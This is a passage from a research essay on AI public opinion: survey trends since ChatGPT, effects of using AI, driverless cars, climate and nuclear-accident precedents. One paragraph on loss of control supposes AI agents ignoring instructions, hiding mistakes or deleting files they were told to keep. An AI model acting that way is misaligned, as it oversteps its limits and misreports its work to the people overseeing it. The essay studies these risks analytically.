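Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%. "Rather unacceptable" went from 23% to 22% and "rather acceptable" from 23% to 21%, so the main change was growth in outright rejection. Two thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured some mixture of human and machine, down from 72%.

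Opinions varied widely by decision. In 2023 about 40% of people wanted humans alone to make the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending treatment, while few objected as strongly to AI that looks for fake news. University graduates' views changed little from 2022, but people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

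Most people wouldn't ask ChatGPT to make any of these seven decisions. If the arrival of chatbots did cause the change, people must have applied their new impression of AI to quite different systems, such as the software a bank uses to assess loans. That's plausible, because the word "AI" covers both. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

But a comparison of two dates can't show that ChatGPT was the cause, because anything else that happened in Switzerland over those 18 months could have contributed. Press coverage of AI roughly tripled, members of parliament raised the subject much more often, and some of the coverage concerned errors and biases that had little to do with anyone's own use of a chatbot. There was also no group of Swiss people whom ChatGPT didn't reach, so nobody can say how opinion would have changed without it. And with only one survey before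 ChatGPT, we can't rule out that acceptance was already falling in 2022. An earlier decline is less likely given that American concern was flat from 2021 to the end of 2022, though Switzerland could have been different. Baumann and colleagues accept that their study doesn't establish the causes.

### Was the jump only American?

The polling firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The average share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) puts it at 50% in 2026. The 13-point jump and the plateau that followed closely match the American pattern. The list of countries changes from year to year, which could account for a point or two but hardly for 13.

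Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, describe a survey better timed for this purpose. They surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and asked new samples some of the same questions between November 2024 and January 2025. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%, with declines in 15 of the 17 countries. The steepest declines were in Brazil (71% to 44%) and India (72% to 55%).

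Concern about risks rose in nine of the countries and fell in none. It went from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany. People's views of the benefits stayed the same in most places, so where the balance of benefits and risks got worse, it was mainly because people saw more risk. The surveys were two years apart, so the change could have happened in the spring of 2023, as in the United States, or at any time up to the end of 2024.

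In the Ipsos surveys, by contrast, the average share who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and in Germany it was 12 points higher in 2025 than in 2022. The questions differ enough to explain part of the conflict. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a favourable statement about products and services, and some people agree with almost any statement. The Melbourne team asked people to weigh the benefits against the risks for themselves, sometimes for a particular use such as hiring or health care. Both surveys show more worry than in 2022, but it remains unclear whether people outside the United States now see AI's benefits as smaller relative to its risks.

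*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), reports that the share of adults who expected AI to have a positive effect on health care fell from 57% in mid-2022 to 51% in August 2023, and was 52% in the summer of 2024. Each survey had more than 4,000 respondents, so the 6-point fall is too large to be chance. The fall was modest, but it was over by the 2023 survey, which fits a quick change followed by a plateau. Health care is one of the uses of AI people like best, so attitudes to AI in general may have changed more.

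The later rise in concern was much larger. Britain's official statistics office, ONS (2026), found that 26% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. From August 2024, the share rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month, similar to the rate among young Americans. As in the Quinnipiac figures, some of the rise probably came from people who had been undecided, because "don't know" answers fell from 10% to 5%. After August 2024, ONS also added self-driving vehicles to the examples in the definition of AI it showed people, which may have brought more dangers to mind.

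On a separate question, the share of British respondents who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed hardly moved (38%, then 36%), so those who turned negative had mostly been neutral before. In June 2026 young adults were as likely as older ones to see more risks than benefits, but much more likely to expect some personal benefit (47% of those under 30, against 16% of those aged 70 and over).

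The early rise in worry was therefore fairly widespread, although its size varied and few surveys can date it to the month. The later rise may be limited to fewer countries. Americans and Britons have become more negative about AI since about 2025, but the Ipsos average for nervousness was no higher in 2026 than in 2024. In Britain, 62% said AI products made them nervous, well above that average, and the share excited by them had dropped by 8 points in a year, to 29%.

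### Expected job losses

Expectations about work, already pessimistic, have also worsened. McClain and Park report that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years in August 2024, and 71% in June 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in each year. Gallup asks about the next ten years, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The figure had been 75% before 2025, so part of that rise reversed a small dip. The Quinnipiac poll showed the largest rise of the three, 14 points over 11 months. Its question sets no time limit, so people may have been thinking of job losses much sooner.

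Young adults used to be less pessimistic than people in mid-career about AI's effect on jobs, but they are now just as pessimistic. Among under-30s, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in the Pew Research Center surveys, and from 62% to 75% in a single year in Gallup's. The share of young adults who told Gallup that AI would create jobs on balance fell from 14% to 5%.

Fear for their careers may have made young people more concerned about AI, but the surveys don't establish this. Young people have the most working years ahead of them, and their expectation of job losses rose by 12 points between the same two surveys in which their general concern rose by 16. But the two don't always rise together. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% over those two years, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Some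 of them may expect to retire before any job losses affect them. Among the young, something else, such as bad news about graduate hiring, could have raised both.

People are also much more worried about the labour market than about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, and only 10% were very concerned. More than twice as many workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general. Most of them can't have been generalising from a threat to their own work, so they probably got the expectation from the news or from people they know.

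## Direct experience: what using, living beside or being harmed by a technology does to opinion

Many people expect the public to take AI risk seriously once AI reaches their own lives. This assumes that using a technology, living beside it or being harmed by it changes what a person thinks of it. If so, opinion should shift about as fast as the technology spreads, after a lag while people react. The shift could go in either direction, since a useful chatbot could make people less worried and a job lost to AI could make them more worried.

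Comparing users with non-users can't prove that using a technology changes opinion, because people choose whether to use it. Users also differ from non-users in age, education and work, which can themselves affect opinion.

### Users and non-users

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about possible causes of human extinction. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. At least part of this gap probably comes from who the users were, though seeing what AI could do may also have alarmed them. Concern was twice as common among under-30s (60%) as among people aged 65 and over (30%), and frequent users in early 2023 were probably young. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other causes on the list, which have little to do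 with chatbots.

In March 2026, YouGov found that 39% of regular AI users expected its effects on society to be positive and 26% expected them to be negative. Among people who had tried AI but didn't use it regularly, 14% were positive and 51% negative. People who had only watched someone else use it were more negative (4% and 62%), as were people who had never seen it in use (2% and 60%). The two polls don't contradict each other, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be afraid that it will kill everyone. The large difference between regular and occasional users could be because use reassures people or because only the people who like AI keep using it.

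In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about particular effects of AI. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, light users had used it less often, and non-users had not used it at all. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI's impact over the next ten years to be negative.

| Expected AI's impact to be negative on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
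|---|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy AI users are much less gloomy than non-users about the country and education, but they expect just as much damage to jobs and privacy. If the gap came only from a general liking or dislike of AI, it should appear for every topic. A more specific explanation is that users can see for themselves whether AI helps them learn, but using a chatbot doesn't show them where their data goes or how many employers are cutting staff.

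Annenberg's two waves also show how selection could produce a trend. In four months, the gap between non-users and heavy users on the first question widened from 12 points to 25, but the groups didn't contain the same people each time. In the spring, about 16 of every 100 adults were non-users, and about 7 of those 16 expected a negative impact. In the summer, about 21 were non-users, and about 11 of those 21 expected a negative impact. The group grew by five and its number of pessimists by four, so its average could have worsened without anyone changing their mind, if people who already disliked AI stopped using it. The widening could also be chance, since the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 14 points after weighting.

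### Following users over time, and assigning use at random

A few studies have questioned the same people before and after they used AI. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares the attitudes of 52 second-language learners before and after they practised speaking with an AI. Most were sceptical or unsure at first, and 75% became more positive. The average improvement was 0.64 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is fairly large. But the study had no comparison group, and some participants may have wanted to be polite about the system they had just been given. People can also enjoy a language exercise with an AI without concluding that AI is safe.

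Longer use may have a different effect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people over more than a year. They came to see themselves as more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. This looks more like people getting used to AI than like growing trust or alarm. But the sample is small, and without a group of non-users we can't tell whether use caused the change or attitudes would have weakened anyway.

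Random assignment solves this problem and also stops people from choosing whether they are users. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023, participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The typical participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes.

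Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or want the government to limit its use. They were no more likely to fear for their own jobs. With groups of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of at least about an eighth of a standard deviation, or 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The measured shifts in opinion must therefore have been at least roughly that large, which is a lot for half an hour of office work.

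The ChatGPT group was also more supportive of progressive social policies. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that using AI made participants think about other workers who might lose out. If so, using a technology can reassure people about it and still make them want the government to protect people from its effects.

These results may not apply more widely. Everyone already had a ChatGPT account, so the study doesn't show how people who avoid AI would react. The tasks suited a chatbot, and nobody had a bad experience comparable to losing a job. The researchers measured opinions straight after the tasks, and the effect may have worn off within days. The date also matters. *Does AI change what people expect from government*, an article from the University of St.Gallen, notes that few workplaces had fully adopted these tools in mid-2023, and that people may come to feel their own jobs are at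 greater risk as AI gets more powerful.

Even a five-minute conversation can have some effect. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants told an AI chatbot or a human listener about an emotional experience. Talking to the AI shifted people's preferences about whom to confide in, even when they hadn't chosen the AI, but those preferences are separate from how dangerous they think AI is.

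The British experiment, the best evidence available, suggests that ordinary use makes people less worried about AI, at least for a while. ChatGPT use in the United States more than doubled between 2023 and 2026 while overall concern stayed level. If the British result applies there too, the spread of chatbots may have slightly reduced concern while other things raised it.

### Why young adults don't fit

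Young Americans use AI a lot and have become more negative about it. In the Annenberg summer survey, 85% of under-30s had used AI in the past month, compared with 66% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of the older group.

We can check how much of this their use could explain. Suppose the whole gap between Annenberg's user groups came from use, so that anyone who became a heavy user would have a 29% chance of expecting a negative impact, and anyone who stopped would have a 54% chance. Among under-30s, 15% were non-users, 48% light users and 37% heavy users. The expected share of pessimists is then

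0.15 × 54% + 0.48 × 40% + 0.37 × 29% ≈ 38%

The same calculation for people aged 65 and over gives about 42%. On these figures, young adults should have been 4 points less pessimistic than older people, but they were 17 points more pessimistic. Even on the most generous assumption about the effect of use, something else must have had an opposite effect several times as large.

Concern about work is one plausible explanation. Among under-30s, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. Second-hand exposure is another, since 57% of under-30s had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, twice the share among the oldest group. Young people may also have more bad experiences that a question about frequency of use doesn't capture, such as being rejected by automated hiring software or having classmates who submit essays written by chatbots.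 These would also be direct exposure, but pollsters rarely ask about them.

In the same survey, young adults were also less likely to be heavy users than people aged 30 to 49 (37% of under-30s against 46%). Someone who uses AI only now and then, because a course or a job requires it, may never get the benefits that make others enthusiastic.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are useful for studying how exposure affects opinion because they run in some cities and not in others. If living near them changes minds, opinion in a city such as San Francisco or Phoenix should diverge from national opinion after they arrive. A good test would ask residents and a national sample the same question before and after the launch. The polls from 2026 can't provide this test because their questions differed and most covered only one place, once.

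Exposure to driverless cars doesn't seem to have transformed opinion yet in Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 county residents. Most were sceptical about the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently taken a driverless ride. Even if all of those passengers had gone from fear to enthusiasm, the county's average would have moved by no more than 5 points. Far more people share the road with the cars than ride in them, so any large local effect would have to come from seeing them in traffic.

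In Toronto, where Waymo wants to test its cars, residents will accept testing only with a human driver at the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). So residents were wary both in a city with driverless taxis and in one still considering whether to allow tests. Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). Nationally, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that Americans may be warming to the cars, although many aren't ready to let a car drive for them. That fits Gallup's finding that fewer people than in 2023 think AI drives worse than humans. But if opinion is also improving in places without driverless taxis, local exposure can't be the only cause.

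Even a perfect set of polls would leave some doubt about how driverless cars affect opinion, since cities differ in more than whether they have the cars. Companies have good reasons to launch in places with friendly officials and curious customers. The experience of living beside the cars also varies. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Waymo's crash rate was below that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. If San Francisco residents are less impressed than Phoenix residents, the smaller safety advantage in their city might be the reason.

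### Weather, which people don't choose

Research on climate change avoids much of the selection problem. People can choose where to live but not whether a particular July is unusually hot, so their exposure to extreme weather is almost random. Researchers have used this to study whether people who live through heatwaves, floods or fires become more worried about climate change.

Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on how experiencing weather and climate affects opinion about climate change, and found weak and mixed effects. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure experience. Of the 32 papers that asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or its effects, 27 found a link with opinion. But people who already worry about climate change are more likely to notice a hot summer and remember it as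 abnormal, so opinion may cause the reported experience. Studies that use weather records avoid this problem, and their results are much less consistent. The largest American study in the review, with 348,500 responses from 1999 to 2017, found slightly more worry where average annual temperatures were higher.

Studies that track changes in opinion over time generally found little or no effect of local temperature. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) later combined a German panel of up to 18,010 voters with data from 514 weather stations and found that unusual local weather between 2016 and 2019 didn't shape people's awareness of climate change as a political problem. When hot spells do affect opinion, the effect usually fades with time.

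People also get used to unusual weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how far the temperature departed from the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. Some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so the researchers could test whether people who had already had several unusual years reacted less to another one.

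After about five years of repeated exposure, people stopped remarking on temperatures that would once have seemed odd. The results suggest that people compare the weather with what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Yet extreme temperatures still made people's social media posts more negative after five to ten years, so people still suffered from the weather after they had stopped finding it unusual.

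A moving baseline can hide a very large change. If conditions change at a steady rate,

perceived change ≈ change per year × age of the baseline in years

If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with one four years earlier, they will always perceive a change of 0.2°C, even after 40 years, when the actual change is 2°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections and found that even late in this century, the average year would feel only slightly warmer than normal, and 26% of years would feel cooler. Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and people can stop talking about the heat while remaining worried about the climate. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a gradual danger becomes more obvious as it grows.

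### Wildfires and the part played by party

Direct experience can have a large effect when the event is violent enough. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used the timing of Californian wildfires to study votes on climate measures that would cost voters money. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect shrank to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. This is better evidence than survey answers because it shows how people voted.

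But the effect was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in areas that Republicans dominate. A fire does the same kind of damage in both, so the difference probably comes from how people explained the fire. After a fire, voters who believe climate change makes fires worse have a reason to support climate measures, while those who blame poor forest management have a reason to support something else. Howe (2021), in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion*, similarly concludes that extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who are already worried, while others misperceive it or attribute it to something else.

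International evidence also suggests that what people blame for a harm matters. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population affected by extreme weather. For five of the seven types of event, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policies. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but neither result held up in further checks. People who thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country were consistently more supportive.

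The exposure figures describe whole countries, so they can't show whether the people who lived through a flood changed their minds. Supporters of climate policy may also be more likely to blame climate change for bad weather, as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge. American evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* found that Democrats, and people who blamed climate change for extreme weather, paid more attention to carbon emissions than to financial information when making choices. Measured exposure to extreme weather was not significantly linked to that attention.

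### Which AI risks people could learn about from experience

Experience seems most likely to change minds when people can see the harm, trace it to its cause, and haven't already learned from their party how to interpret it. Wildfires near Democratic voters meet the first two conditions, and party loyalty adds to their effect. Slow warming is hard to see because people keep adjusting their sense of what is normal. These conditions come mostly from climate research, so they are a reasonable guess about AI rather than an established rule.

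A few AI risks meet all three fairly well. Neighbours can see a data centre and know who built it. Opposition to new ones nearby grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between Annenberg's two survey waves, though nobody has shown that living near one caused the increase. Driverless car crashes and some of the harm chatbots do to individuals are also easy to see and trace. For example, a parent who finds a disturbing conversation on a child's phone can read what the chatbot wrote.

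Job losses are visible but hard to trace to AI. A worker who loses a job may not know whether the employer replaced them with AI, lost customers, or blamed AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Someone who never gets an interview has even less evidence. If AI reduces hiring gradually, many people could suffer from it for years and blame the economy or themselves. By contrast, people already expect AI to damage privacy, but victims often don't notice when their own data is leaked or misused.

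Loss of control of AI is the hardest risk to learn about from direct experience, because its worst outcome, human extinction, would leave nobody to change their mind. Smaller failures could come first, such as an AI agent that ignores an instruction, hides a mistake or deletes files it was told to leave alone. But mainly programmers and AI companies' staff can see and trace these failures, and even they may find them unremarkable after a few years of fixing them. If most people use AI that works well, their experience will probably make them feel safer while they don't see these problems. They would then have to learn about the danger second-hand, from reports of accidents or from people who had seen the failures.

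## Accidents: how nuclear power lost and regained public support

Most people have learned about the dangers of nuclear power from the news. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, apparently without harming anyone's health. On 26 April 1986 an explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout across Europe. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in Japan. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, point out that Western Europeans knew about Chernobyl only because officials and journalists told them. Radiation is invisible, and its effects on health would appear only later, in statistics.

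Polls from before and after the accidents can show how far opinion moved, how many weeks that took, and how much of the change remained a year or more later. These are separate measurements, because a modest shift can outlast a large one by decades.

### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power was fairly popular in the United States in the 1970s. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which 48% favoured building more plants and 31% opposed it, leaving about a fifth undecided. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, follows a similar question that the Harris Poll asked repeatedly. The table shows how far supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents.

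| Date of Harris Poll | Supporters' lead |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Supporters' lead over opponents fell by 25 points within weeks. The lead shrinks by 2 points when 1% of adults switch from support to opposition, so this was equivalent to about one adult in eight changing sides. Supporters had regained 18 of the 25 points by August. They lost ground again when a presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, then partly recovered. After nine months, they were still missing 14 of the 25 points.

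The recovery probably didn't go much further. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, screened about 230 American surveys and found that two years after the accident, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 5 to 10 points on average. Men had almost returned to their earlier views, but women, who had moved much further against nuclear power, had not.

The standard collection of these polls is a 1994 review by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay that draws on the review, reports that support fell from about 60% before the accident to 45% just after, while opposition rose from about 30% to 45%. These figures are close to the Harris result, although the levels vary between pollsters.

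Opinions about safety hardly changed. In October 1978, 64% of Americans thought nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 67% the week after the accident. The share answering "very safe" fell by 5 points, but "not so safe" gained only 2. Many people therefore turned against new plants without deciding that the existing ones were unsafe. They may have wanted to wait for more information, since two thirds or more approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were settled. Only 15% to 20% wanted to shut every plant permanently.

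In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected ballot measures that would have severely restricted nuclear power, although Oregon voters passed one. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident, so it can't have started the industry's decline.

### Chernobyl

Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes American opinion as strongly favourable before Three Mile Island, ambivalent after it, and strongly opposed from Chernobyl onwards. In March 1999, thirteen years after Chernobyl, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Something besides an accident on another continent, such as distrust of the industry or the unsolved problem of nuclear waste, probably helped to sustain the opposition for that long.

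The timing is clearer in the Netherlands, where researchers surveyed a sample of citizens two months before the Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again one month, six months and 19 months after it. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports that attitudes were more hostile after one month and had softened by six months, but at 19 months were more hostile than in any earlier survey. If the researchers had stopped at six months, they would have concluded that the effect was wearing off. The second rise in hostility could have come from the accident or from a later event.

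Dutch opinion didn't recover much over the following years. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) found that about 60% had a negative attitude towards large-scale nuclear energy from 1986 to 1993. Almost 90% opposed building new plants.

### Fukushima

The effect of Fukushima was smaller in most places. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed a poll of 23,331 people in 41 countries, not including Japan. Interviewers asked people for their current view of nuclear energy and the view they had held before the accident. By these answers, the share in favour fell from 51% to 46.5%. The interviews took place 10 to 30 days after the accident, so the shift took about a month at most.

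However, people gave the "before" figure from memory, just after answering questions about the disaster. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change. The Dutch panel is another reason for caution, since the changes people reported in their own attitudes after Chernobyl were only weakly related to the changes researchers had measured.

*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, immediately after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and again that October. Average acceptance fell only moderately. People's answers correlated highly from one survey to the next, so those who had liked nuclear power most before the accident generally still did afterwards. They seem to have interpreted Fukushima in the light of what they already believed. *Understanding Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy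 After the Fukushima Accident* found that Swiss acceptance was still lower two years later, so the drop was fairly lasting.

In 2008 British researchers had argued that any further major accident, anywhere in the world, would dramatically change support for new reactors, because the public had only reluctantly accepted nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Poortinga (2014) returned to this prediction after Fukushima and suggested that Britons might see the accident as too far away, or blame the tsunami. Other surveys found little or no change in Britain after the accident, contrary to the prediction.

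### Why the same news moved some countries more

Across the 41 countries, the change in support after Fukushima ranged from almost nothing in Spain to a fall of 19 points in Iraq. Support fell by 15 points in Bangladesh, 14 in China and 12 in South Korea. An earlier team had analysed the same poll and concluded that support fell more in countries further from the accident. Latré and colleagues used a model better suited to people grouped within countries and found that support fell more in countries closer to it.

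Even that result is no longer significant without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. People in those places had more reason to fear the fallout, but many also lived under governments with ambitious nuclear plans and had been more supportive to begin with, so their support could fall further. In China, 84% had been in favour before the accident, so a clear majority still was afterwards.

Other plausible explanations did no better. The size of the fall in support wasn't related to how much of a country's electricity came from nuclear power or to how free its press was. Support fell more in countries that were building reactors, perhaps because people there were already arguing about them, but that result depended on including China and Russia.

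Detailed comparisons suggest that politics matters more. After Three Mile Island, over 75% of French people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that nobody would tell them the truth about it. Yet 45% wanted to continue the nuclear programme and 37% opposed it, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Support was slightly stronger than before the accident. Few people expected to influence a policy that the central government had already decided.

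Koopmans and Duyvendak compared protest after Chernobyl in four countries, using newspaper reports from 1975 to 1989. Protest surged in Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland, and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Average radiation doses were higher in Germany and Switzerland than in the other two. But contamination varied enormously within countries. Some places in France had up to 400 times the normal level, and nobody could say in the first weeks which country had suffered most.

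Germans had been fighting over a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The opposition Social Democrats already opposed the plant, and that autumn they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. In France, all the major parties still backed nuclear power after the accident. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on two new plants, and the few rallies that followed drew only a few dozen people.

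The Dutch case is especially useful because attitudes there did become more hostile to nuclear power. An accident can change what people think without increasing political demand if there is no active movement or if the government removes what people would have protested against. The Dutch government made a concession by postponing the plants, so the lack of protest doesn't show that public opinion had no influence.

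### Germany's exit in 2011

Germany reacted to Fukushima faster than almost any other country. In October 2010 Angela Merkel's government had abandoned an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power. Within days of the accident it ordered the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors to shut, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022.

Fukushima alone can't explain this, because France, Britain, Finland and the United States all continued with nuclear power after the accident, as did China, despite the 14-point fall in support there. The German government was also returning to a policy that an earlier government had written into law. It faced the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, and opinion had shifted markedly among the government's own supporters, who might have voted for another party.

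Germany's exit from nuclear power therefore owed much to decades of organised opposition before the accident. Germans who wanted to leave nuclear power already had a plan, parties to vote for, and a government that could lose votes over the issue. Of the 41 countries, Iraq had the largest fall in support, but Iraqis had none of these advantages and no nuclear power plants to close, so the fall had no comparable effect on policy.

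### Had opinion already turned before Three Mile Island?

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how the American media had described nuclear power since 1945. They looked for "packages", each a central idea with the images and phrases that usually accompany it. The early coverage mostly treated nuclear power as progress. By the late 1970s that package had rivals, including "public accountability", in which companies put profit before safety and answer to nobody, and "runaway", in which people have created something they can't control.

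On this account, Americans interpreted the Three Mile Island accident through criticisms of nuclear power they already knew. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting the accident. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, which partly follows Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four anti-nuclear "packages", or ways of framing the issue, in the 34 years before it. Popular culture had also helped make such criticisms familiar. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company that covers it up, opened less than two weeks before the accident.

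Earlier accidents fit this argument. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* notes that several American nuclear accidents between the 1950s and early 1970s attracted far less attention, even though some killed people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Three Mile Island was also a better news story. It went on for days, officials contradicted one another, and there was little other news that week. In the first week, 40% of evening television news coverage was about the accident.

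Polls about building a plant near people's own homes provide better evidence. Acceptance of local plants had been declining since the early 1970s, and by October 1978 Americans opposed a plant in their community by 56% to 35%. When pollsters repeated the question shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the answers had barely changed. Most of the opposition to local plants therefore developed before Three Mile Island, when no nuclear plant accident was as well known.

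But critical coverage alone can't explain why national support fell when it did. Rankin and colleagues describe support for building more plants somewhere in the country as fairly steady through the later 1970s, although the *Resources* article reports some growth in opposition in the months before the accident. Either way, support didn't fall in those years by anything like the 25 points it later lost in a few weeks. Most likely, years of criticism gave people a way to interpret an accident and turned many against living near a plant, and Three Mile Island then triggered the national fall. Earlier criticism may also have limited that fall, because people who already opposed new plants couldn't switch to opposing them.

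### How support came back

American support for nuclear power has since recovered, though the trend depends on what pollsters ask. In Rosa's 1999 figure, 60% opposed building more plants. Gallup asks whether people favour using nuclear energy to provide electricity, and 57% did in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Many Americans apparently accepted the existing plants but opposed building more. The later figures are from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and, for 2015 and 2016, from Common Dreams (2016).

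| Year | Favour using nuclear energy |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% |
| 2010 | 62% |
| 2015 | 51% |
| 2016 | 44% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Support for nuclear power was lower after Fukushima than in 2010, but it stayed ahead of opposition until 2015. Opposition then rose from 43% to 54% in one year, without a new accident. Republican support fell by 15 points and Democratic support by 8. Gallup points to low petrol prices, which may have made energy seem less urgent. The 11-point rise in opposition was larger than the lasting rise after Three Mile Island, which was about 7 points in the Harris Poll, so opinion can shift substantially without a famous accident.

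Support for building more plants has recovered too. Pew Research Center found that the share in favour rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, or about 3 points a year. Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share who wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power rose in both parties between 2022 and 2026, from 42% to 54% among Republicans and from 32% to 38% among Democrats.

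Support for nuclear power seems to have grown because people wanted the electricity, not because they had forgotten the risk. Bisconti Research (2026) finds that support is higher among people who consider energy a more serious problem. Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 may have helped, and notes that technology companies now want nuclear power for their AI data centres. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has separated their effects from that of the long absence of accidents in the United States.

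Opposition to nearby plants has been more durable. Support for a plant in people's own area was 34% in 2001, nearly the same as Harris found in 1978, and 45% in March 2026, when 53% were opposed (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 67% of women oppose a local plant, compared with 38% of men. The difference between the sexes that Rankin and colleagues described in 1981 is still large.

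### What an accident needs to leave a lasting mark

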